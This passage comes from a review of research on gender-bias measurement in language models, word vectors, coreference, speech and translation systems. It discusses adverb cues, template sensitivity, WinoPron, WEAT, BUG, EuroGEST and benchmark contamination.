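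The disagreement may be less serious than it sounds, because the scores from any two rules had correlations of 0.84 to 0.92. Du and colleagues measured agreement with a stricter statistic, which also falls when one rule spreads its scores more widely than another. The rules may therefore rank words similarly while disagreeing about how gendered each word is. Similar rankings would be enough for choosing the most feminine adverbs, but not for matching a feminine adverb with an equally strong masculine one.

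The same problem exists outside word vectors. *Toward Valid Measurement Of (Un)fairness For Generative AI* (2025) examines three metrics presented as measuring stereotyping and concludes that their methods and scales are too different to compare.

Rewording the test sentences is a harder check. In *Quantifying Social Biases Using Templates is Unreliable*, Seshadri, Pezeshkpour and Singh (2022) rewrote templates from four kinds of test without changing their basic meaning, then tested versions of the language model RoBERTa. In the sentiment test, 13 of the 40 rewritten templates led to a different conclusion from the original. Nine lost a statistically significant bias towards men, one switched to a bias towards women, and three gained a bias towards men.

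Another of their tests is closer to the adverb test because it measures whether the model links character traits more with men or with women. The table gives the percentage of traits that the model linked more with men for each wording.

| Wording | Positive traits | Negative traits | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "is" | 21.7 | 21.1 | 0.6 |
| "was" | 66.5 | 71.0 | −4.4 |
| "can be described as" | 6.1 | 2.7 | 3.4 |

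Changing "is" to "was" tripled the share of male-leaning traits, so whether the model links most traits with women depends on the wording. The difference between positive and negative traits changed much less, although it reversed direction. The adverb gap is also a difference between two groups of words in the same sentence, so it is probably less sensitive to wording than a raw masculine share. Nobody has confirmed this by rewording the 2024 template. An easy check would be to put "I said gently" before the quotation instead of after it.

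Selvam and colleagues did a similar test with Winogender, counting how often a system changed its answer when "she" replaced "he". With the original sentences, the larger version of the question-answering model UnifiedQA changed its answer in 15.4% of the pairs and the medium-sized version in 16.7%. After they added clauses such as "who just returned from the beach" to the occupation, the figures were 23.5% and 14.8%. With these clauses, the larger model went from slightly less biased than the medium-sized one to clearly more biased.

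Their other changes are weaker evidence. Replacing words with near-synonyms raised the figure for a model based on SpanBERT from 5.8% to 7.9%, which is only five more of the 240 pairs and could be chance. They also added adjectives that they assumed wouldn't affect gender bias, but these included "beautiful", "gentle", "aggressive" and "arrogant", which other researchers use as stereotype cues. A system that reacted to those words may have been showing the bias that the test was meant to measure.

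### Are the sentences sound?

*WinoPron* (Gautam, Steuer and colleagues, 2024) criticised and repaired Winogender. Of Winogender's 120 templates, 89 used "he" or "she", 27 used "his" or "her" as a possessive, and four used "him" or "her" as an object. Some paired sentences also differed where they should have been identical, and 17% of the templates needed changes to work with singular "they".

The new version has 360 templates, with 120 for each grammatical form, and adds the newer pronoun "xe". Two of the researchers wrote the sentences and agreed on every answer. A third person checked the sentences and confirmed a single correct answer for 98.2% of them.

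All nine systems tested scored lower on the new sentences, by ten points on average. Much of the drop probably came from adding object pronouns, which were hard for every system, so it doesn't mean that errors in the old sentences had inflated scores by ten points. The largest model, FLAN-T5-xxl, was 96.3% accurate with subject pronouns such as "he" and "she" but 78.6% accurate with object pronouns such as "him" and "her".

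In the repaired test, Gautam and colleagues counted an error as biased only if the system could solve the same pair of sentences with a different pronoun, which separates bias from inability to do the task. In two versions of SpanBERT, no occupation had a biased response to both "she" and "her" as an object. One version was biased towards linking "manager" with "them" but against linking it with "their". A stereotype about managers should apply whatever the pronoun's grammatical form, so some of what researchers took for gender bias in older tests may be a reaction to particular word forms.

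These repairs change only the sentences. WinoPron keeps most of Winogender's occupations, so any doubts about those occupations remain. It also has only one set of templates for each occupation, a limitation noted in the paper.

A great advantage of constructed sentences over natural ones is that the researcher can change a single word and keep everything else the same. Gautam and colleagues point out that swapping the pronoun in a natural sentence may leave it ungrammatical or incoherent. If a Czech translation changes from *statečná* to *statečný* when "suavely" replaces "gently", the adverb must have caused the change, unless it came from randomness in the system. A collection of novels would show this less clearly, because gentle and suave speakers also differ in what they say and to whom.

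But the researcher still doesn't know which property of the adverb mattered, and the result applies only to that kind of sentence. The criticisms of templates are good reasons to use many of them and to report how much the results vary. Controlled sentences are still worth using, because without them it would be very hard to separate the effect of a stereotype from the effects of everything else in a text.

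### Checking the validity of "gently"

Jacobs and Wallach treat construct validity as a matter of degree and describe seven kinds of evidence for it. For each kind, the table lists a question about an adverb test that includes "gently".

| Kind of validity | Question |
|---|---|
| Face | Does the feminine label look plausible? |
| Content | Do the adverbs cover the belief that the test is about, and nothing else? |
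| Convergent | Does the adverb gap agree with other measures of stereotyping? |
| Discriminant | Does the gap avoid responding to unrelated properties, such as how common a word is? |
| Predictive | Does the gap predict related behaviour outside the test? |
| Hypothesis | Does the gap behave as theory suggests, for instance by shrinking after training on gentle male speakers? |
| Consequential | What happens when people use the gap to choose or improve systems? |

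"Gently" easily passes the first check, since few people would be surprised by its feminine label. Content validity is doubtful as long as nobody has written down the belief the list is meant to measure. If the belief is that women speak softly, the list needs several adverbs for soft speech. If it is that women are kind, "gently" belongs with "warmly". Discriminant validity again raises the problem of sentiment and neutral adverbs, which the 2024 results can't settle.

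The 2024 suite provides some evidence on convergent validity because it measured the same systems in two ways. In Spanish, ONLINE-W had a much larger adverb gap than GPT-4, but GPT-4's gap was more than twice as large as ONLINE-W's for characters whose gender the text left open, such as "the pretty nurse". GPT-4's small adverb gap may partly be a floor effect. Still, if only one gap were reported as "the system's gender stereotyping", the choice of gap would determine which system appeared to stereotype more.

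Consequential validity is also weak if developers treat a small gap as the goal. A system can get a gap of zero by using the masculine for everybody, so a company that chooses its system by the adverb gap alone could misgender more women.

### Is it an error to follow the cue?

Even a perfectly valid test would leave open whether a system does anything wrong when it treats a nurse as a woman. One side argues that the system is just using a true statistic. Suppose that a text mentions 1,000 nurses, 900 of them women, without giving anyone's gender, and that the target language forces a choice. The outcome depends on the system's rule:

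| Rule | Women misgendered | Men misgendered | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always feminine | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Feminine 90% of the time, at random | 90 | 90 | 180 |
| Coin toss | 450 | 50 | 500 |
| Always masculine | 900 | 0 | 900 |

If only the total matters, always choosing the feminine is best. Blodgett and colleagues accept the related point that a language model needn't rate two sentences equally likely if one of them is true.

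The other side objects that the rule with the fewest errors makes all of them about the same people. It would misgender male nurses every time, and the translations would show a profession with no men in it, contrary to the statistic. The second rule represents the profession accurately but makes nearly twice as many errors, and no rule for guessing can avoid both problems.

The argument from statistics also justifies a system's guesses only when they match the facts, not when they follow a mistaken popular belief. In the American figures, for example, most accountants are women, so a system that assumes accountants are men will be wrong more often than right.

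It is weaker still for "gently", because no official figures show who speaks gently. Counts from fiction could help with translating fiction, but an adverb can be more typical of women's speech without making the speaker more likely to be a woman than a man. This was true of the adverb in the earlier example, which followed equal numbers of men's and women's lines.

The target language doesn't always force a choice of gender either, although neutral wording can sound less natural or change the tone. The 2024 systems used neutral wording hardly more often when the speaker's gender was unknown, which suggests that they sometimes guessed a gender even when neutral wording was available.

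The best argument against guessing is that a translation turns a probability into a statement. It may be reasonable to believe that a particular nurse is probably a woman, but the Spanish *la enfermera* means that she is one, and a reader who doesn't see the English can't know that the system guessed. For translation, it therefore seems better to keep the ambiguity where the target language allows it, and to treat a guess as a compromise where it doesn't.

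People can reasonably disagree about whether a system should rely on the cue, because they weigh accuracy, fairness to individuals and natural wording differently. Jacobs and Wallach argue that disagreements about values should be stated openly rather than hidden in the mathematics of a measure. A researcher who calls a gap of zero "unbiased" has already assumed that the system should not rely on the cue. In ambiguous cases, it is more accurate to call the gap a measure of how much the system relies on the cue, and to argue separately about whether it should.

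Both sides should agree about cases where the text gives the person's gender. If the text calls a nurse "he", it doesn't matter that 90% of nurses are women. Dawkins and colleagues found that about half of the systems they tested were still not robust to stereotyped descriptions in such cases, and statistics about occupations can't justify those errors. The argument over guessing is about systems like Unbabel-Tower70B, which followed the description in ambiguous Spanish cases but almost always followed the pronoun when there was one.

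### Lists with only two genders

Almost all these lists place words on a scale from masculine to feminine. Antoniak and Mimno warn that reducing gender to two extremes can distort what a measure shows and reinforce those categories. Du and colleagues and Selvam and colleagues acknowledge the same limitation in their studies.

Placing words on a single scale from female to male also hides differences between them. An adverb in the middle might have no association with gender, or equally strong associations with women and with men. Two separate scores would distinguish these cases, and Gautam and colleagues found evidence that they are needed. The larger version of SpanBERT was biased towards linking "baker" with "her", "their" and "xyr" (the possessive of "xe"), but it wasn't biased against linking "baker" with "his". A test that only subtracts one gender's score from the other's would miss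 this.

It would also miss systems that fail mainly with other pronouns. Two specialised coreference systems did well with "he" and "she" in WinoPron, but were close to chance with singular "they" and far below chance with "xe". The FLAN-T5 models showed no large difference between the pronouns, so the problem can be avoided. Pronouns are also an imperfect guide to people's gender, and Gautam and colleagues want researchers to justify treating them as a sign of it.

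Using two categories in translation has a practical justification, because most Spanish adjectives have a masculine and a feminine form. Counting those forms describes the output accurately, even though it doesn't describe everyone's gender. The 2024 suite also records neutral translations, but it has no cues associated with non-binary people, and labelling an adverb "neutral" doesn't create that association. Adding such cues would require new research with non-binary people on which words others associate with them, because the workforce statistics and trait surveys behind the existing lists covered only women and men.

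## Checking whether scores hold in natural text and in current systems

A score from sentences constructed for a test is most useful if it predicts how a system treats natural text. Most of the evidence on this comes from occupations rather than adverbs. None of the main studies matched their masculine and feminine cues for sentiment, so even a result that holds in natural text may partly reflect the cues' pleasantness or status.

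### From word vectors to applications

Researchers often measured bias in word vectors because it was easy, and assumed that programs built on those vectors would have the same bias. Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020), in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, tested that assumption. They used the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT), which compares two lists, such as words for maths and words for the arts:

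lean of a word = average similarity to male words − average similarity to female words

effect size = (average lean of maths words − average lean of arts words) / standard deviation of the leans

The researchers made vectors with different amounts of bias in two ways. First, they removed sentences from the training text. Removing sentences like "She was a talented housekeeper" weakened the stereotype, and removing similar sentences with "he" strengthened it. Second, they moved finished vectors closer together or further apart. They used the vectors to build coreference systems in English and hate-speech detectors in English and Spanish, and compared WEAT scores with each system's difference in performance between groups.

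No correlation held across all conditions. In coreference, WEAT had a moderate positive correlation with the WinoBias gap for vectors from the program word2vec, but none for vectors from the program fastText. For gender bias in Spanish hate-speech detection, no condition showed a positive correlation.

The Spanish work also revealed a problem with translated word lists. In the existing Spanish version of WEAT, almost all the nouns for both science and art were grammatically feminine, like *ciencia* and *novela*. Nouns of the same grammatical gender tend to have similar vectors, so the test partly measured grammar. The researchers replaced many of these nouns with adjectives that have both masculine and feminine forms.

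Katô and Miyao (2024), in *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings*, objected that WEAT and the WinoBias gap had mostly tested different stereotypes, such as linking boys with maths and linking men with medicine. They made 45 sets of vectors and calculated WEAT with the occupations and pronouns from WinoBias. Its correlation with the WinoBias gap was between 0.83 and 0.91, compared with between −0.22 and 0.11 when they used the original word lists.

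The reanalysis shows that a vector score can predict an application's behaviour when both use the same words. But matching words didn't help much with gender bias in hate-speech detection, where the correlations ranged from −0.14 to 0.33. Katô and Miyao had also created the differences between their vectors by strengthening or weakening the link between gender and those occupations or similar words, which made a high correlation easier to get than it would be among unaltered systems. Even vectors with a WEAT score of zero led to a coreference gap of about ten points.

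*Choose Your Lenses* (2022) reports a similar result for language models. An internal measure of bias correlated strongly with bias in applications when researchers calculated both on the same dataset, but the correlation disappeared when they used different datasets (*r*² = 0.025). An adverb score is therefore a poor guide to how a system will treat occupations, which fits the different rankings of GPT-4 and ONLINE-W in the 2024 suite.

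### The same occupations in a different task

Scores may not hold when the task changes, even if the words stay the same. In *Bias in Language Models* (2024), Lum, Anthis and colleagues tested seven models with the 40 WinoBias occupations. In the short tests, the models worked out whom a pronoun referred to or continued a fragment such as "accountant is". In the longer tasks, they wrote bedtime stories, descriptions of imaginary users for product designers, and exercises for people learning English. The researchers generated 30 or 64 texts for each occupation and task, and used the pronouns to classify each text as about a man or a woman.

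Three kinds of score measured how closely the output followed stereotypes, how far it was from an equal gender split for each occupation, and how much it favoured men overall. Among three sizes of Llama 2, the middle one was the least biased on all three short tests. On longer texts, it was the least biased in only two of the nine comparisons, while choosing a size at random would have been right in three on average.

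The study tested only three sizes of one model and four of another, too few to rule out a moderate correlation. Results on the three longer tasks were also inconsistent with each other, so replacing WinoBias with bedtime stories wouldn't give a general measure of bias either. A developer who wants to measure bias in stories should test the model's stories directly.

### Sentences from real text

Real sentences are usually longer and more varied than constructed ones. In *Collecting a Large-Scale Gender Bias Dataset for Coreference Resolution and Machine Translation*, Levy, Lazar and Stanovsky (2021) present BUG, a dataset of 108,419 real sentences. They searched Wikipedia and medical research for 14 grammatical patterns that link an occupation to a pronoun, and labelled the occupations using American employment figures. Most of the sentences are meant to be determined cases.

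Three translation systems did better on stereotypical than on anti-stereotypical sentences in all eight languages tested. The gaps ranged from 12 to 24 points, with about 16 in Spanish and 20 to 24 in Czech. Levy and colleagues say these gaps are similar to those in earlier template tests, which suggests that the template results aren't due only to the use of artificial sentences.

However, masculine defaults may explain some of the gap. About 76% of the pronouns in BUG are masculine, and about two thirds of the sentences with a gendered occupation label involve a typically male job. If the pronouns in those sentences are also about 76% masculine, about 83% of the stereotypical sentences are about men, compared with 63% of the anti-stereotypical ones. A system that translated everybody as a man would then be right 20 percentage points more often on the stereotypical sentences without using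 any stereotypes. A balanced subset of 25,844 sentences avoids this problem, but the main translation results come from the full collection.

Labelling errors may also widen the gap. People checked about 1,700 sentences and judged 85% of the gender labels correct. One error is in "Hiei's captain ordered her crew to abandon ship", where "her" could refer to the ship. BUG labels the captain as female, so a masculine translation counts as wrong.

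On the checked sentences, the coreference system SpanBERT had a gap of 6.0 points. Training it on anti-stereotypical sentences from BUG reduced the gap to 2.9 points and lowered overall accuracy from 65.1% to 64.1%. We would expect this reduction if stereotypes caused part of the gap. But real sentences about male and female nurses can also differ in topic and tone, and BUG doesn't control for those differences.

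### Whole statements instead of single words

A whole statement can express a belief more clearly than one adverb. *EuroGEST* (Rowe, Klimaszewski and colleagues, 2025) extends the 3,565 English sentences in GEST, which express 16 stereotypes, to 29 other European languages using Google Translate. Removing doubtful translations left about 71,000 sentences. Translators who checked a sample agreed with 95.9% of the gender labels.

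The test compares how probable a model finds the masculine and feminine versions of a sentence. For "I am emotional" in Slovak, these are *Som emotívny* and *Som emotívna*. If a sentence has no gendered form, the researchers add words such as "he said" or "she said". They average the log probabilities of the pieces of text in each version, giving *m* for the masculine and *f* for the feminine:

masculine score = e^*m* / (e^*m* + e^*f*)

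A score of 0.5 means the model favours neither version. To get an overall result, the researchers divide the average score for masculine stereotypes by the average for feminine ones. A ratio above 1 indicates stereotyping, even if the model generally favours masculine forms.

All 24 models had higher masculine scores for the masculine stereotypes. The strongest stereotypes were that women are beautiful, empathetic and neat, and that men are leaders, strong, tough and professional. Larger models generally had stronger stereotypes than smaller ones in the same family, and training models to follow instructions didn't consistently weaken the stereotypes.

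A simple link between pleasantness and women can't explain these results, because "leader" and "professional" are also flattering. But the statements aren't matched for sentiment or type.

EuroGEST supports most, but not all, of the labels that gender experts helped choose. Statements portraying women as weak, or men as sexual or as providers, had neutral or reversed associations in most languages. In Czech, statements about childish men leaned feminine in all three models compared most closely. Rowe and colleagues caution that these probabilities don't predict whether a model will discriminate in a particular use.

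### When words outweigh a voice

Systems that take speech as input may also use the speaker's voice as a cue to gender. Liu, Mitra and colleagues (2026), in *Voice or Stereotype?*, tested how five such systems combine the voice with what the speaker talks about. A language model wrote first-person passages in English, Spanish and Mandarin about stereotypically masculine, feminine or neutral topics, without any words that gave the speaker's gender. A synthetic male voice and a synthetic female voice each read ten passages of each kind in each language, which made 180 recordings.

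The researchers checked that the topic hadn't changed how male or female the voices sounded, then asked each system for one word describing the speaker's gender. The table gives the percentage of answers that contradicted the voice. In the last three columns, a male voice reads a feminine passage or a female voice reads a masculine one.

| System | Topic matches voice | Neutral topic | Mismatch, English | Mismatch, Spanish | Mismatch, Mandarin |
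|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-audio | 2 | 29 | 100 | 85 | 83 |
| Gemini 2.5 Live | 0 | 3 | 20 | 55 | 50 |
| GLM-4-Voice | 36 | 48 | 55 | 44 | 75 |
| Kimi-Audio | 0 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 55 |
| Step-Audio-2 | 3 | 27 | 50 | 20 | 20 |

GPT-4o-audio could evidently use the voice, since it was wrong only 2% of the time when the topic matched the voice. When they didn't match, it usually followed the topic. Kimi-Audio followed the voice every time in English and Spanish, and Step-Audio-2 did so in most Spanish and Mandarin cases, so Liu and colleagues go too far in concluding that every model relies on the content and not the voice. Each mismatch figure covers at most 20 recordings, so one answer changes it by five points or more.

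Across the three languages combined, a more feminine topic raised the odds of a "female" answer in all five systems. Each step from masculine to neutral to feminine multiplied those odds by 1.7 for GLM-4-Voice and 24.3 for Gemini. However, the researchers didn't match the passages for sentiment or status.

The effect also depended on the task. In one-sentence summaries, which required the third person, the systems used "she" more often for feminine topics. When they paraphrased a passage or translated it into English in the first person, they added almost no gendered pronouns. The systems replied in a fixed voice, so testing whether that voice became more feminine could not have revealed the bias. A test needs a task that requires the system to express gender and allows its answer to vary.

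### Occupations in recent language models

Occupation still affects the gender that recent models give a person, but their default is not always masculine. Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026), in *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, studied four versions of OLMo 3, an open model whose developers released a version after each stage of training. The versions wrote 9,600 narratives about people in 15 occupations from prompts that did not specify gender. Another model then classified the person's gender in each narrative, and it was right 90.5% of the time in a check where the prompts did specify gender.

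The odds of writing about a woman were 2.31, 2.77 and 3.14 times as high for the three later versions as for the version before any fine-tuning. In all but the most male-dominated occupations, women appeared more often than they do in the American workforce. But the stereotypes remained, with the odds of a woman 8.21 times as high for secretaries as for artists, and 0.006 times as high for carpenters.

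The result supports the labels at the extremes. But if nearly all nurses in a model's stories are already women, a feminine cue can hardly raise that share. This ceiling effect is the reverse of the floor effect in translation.

Gadhia and colleagues also measured how favourably the narratives presented people. In a separate set of narratives whose prompts specified gender, teachers scored 1.20 standard deviations above artists, and mechanics scored 0.95 below artists. The gap between teachers and mechanics is more than ten times the difference between women and men in the earliest version. The study didn't match masculine and feminine occupations on this measure.

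Status may matter even within one line of work. In *An Empirical Investigation of Gender Stereotype Representation in Large Language Models* (2025), Google's Gemini had to choose between two roles when the prompt contained "she". It chose a chef over a sous chef 7% of the time and never chose a manager over an assistant. A stereotype about cooking can't easily explain the chef result, so the system may have partly linked "she" with the junior role.

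Tone can also act as a cue. *DAIQ* (2025) examined what models infer about people from their questions. One model associated women with empathetic, detail-oriented questions, and another associated men with direct, analytical ones. This makes an effect of "gently" in the adverb test more plausible, but the questions also differed in profession, so the associations can't be attributed to tone alone.

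### When a model answers "they"

For certain occupations, the most likely pronoun in some models is now "they" rather than "he" or "she". *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (2026) lists the most likely pronoun for each occupation in ten models. For "manager", it was "he" in seven models, "they" in two and "she" in one. For "librarian", it was "she" in six, "he" in three and "they" in one.

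Neutral answers can follow a stereotype. One of the ten models favoured "they" for librarians, teachers and hairdressers but "he" for managers and brokers. If a test discarded "they", only "he" would remain for these occupations, and the pattern would look like a masculine default.

Forcing a model to choose a gender can give a very different result from asking an open question. *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input* (2026) tested models on pictures of workers whose gender was unclear. When asked to describe what the person was doing, most of the models used neutral wording almost every time. When they had to choose a gender, they mostly chose "male", even for florists. Together, the two questions measure how often a model avoids guessing and which gender it favours when it has to guess.

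Different tests of the same models still disagree. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) studied 16 reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. On StereoSet, twelve preferred gender stereotypes and none preferred the opposite. On Winogender, six leaned male, four female, and six showed no clear lean. The sizes of the two biases correlated at only 0.38, which could be due to chance with so few models. Some disagreement is unsurprising, because a model can lean male in general without following stereotypes about jobs.

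### Familiar tests and translations with more than one answer

A model may do well on a published test because its training data included the test sentences. *WinoWhat* (2025) describes evidence of this for the Winograd Schema Challenge, a set of pronoun puzzles whose format inspired WinoBias and Winogender. Many of the challenge's sentences have appeared on web pages used for training, and accuracy falls considerably on versions that reduce this overlap.

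That evidence is about accuracy, not gender bias, but a model that had memorised the answers to WinoBias would do well on both pro-stereotypical and anti-stereotypical items. The gap between its two scores would shrink even if it still stereotyped people elsewhere. The words and translations from the 2024 suite are public too, so later systems may have been trained on them. Searching the training data for exact copies can miss reworded ones, and outsiders usually can't see that data. A safer check is to write new sentences with the same cues and keep them private until after the test.

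*Failure of contextual invariance in large language models* (2026) turned Winogender sentences into fill-in-the-blank questions and put another sentence in front of them, which changed the pronoun probabilities in all the models tested. Scores from isolated sentences may therefore not apply to the same sentences in a longer text.

At the *4th Workshop on Gender-Inclusive Translation Technologies (GITT 2026)*, Shushen Manakhimova and Ekaterina Lapshinova-Koltunski presented work on whether emotions signal gender in translated Amazon reviews. This question is close to the problem of separating sentiment from stereotype, but it concerns text that customers wrote for their own purposes.

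At the same workshop, Michal Měchura described plans to rebuild Fairslator, a tool that works with any translation system. It detects ambiguous wording, asks the user what it means and rewrites the translation to match. Google, Microsoft, DeepL and others have also added ways to rewrite translations in a different gender. A test that records only the first translation would miss the user's chance to correct it, so it should record both.
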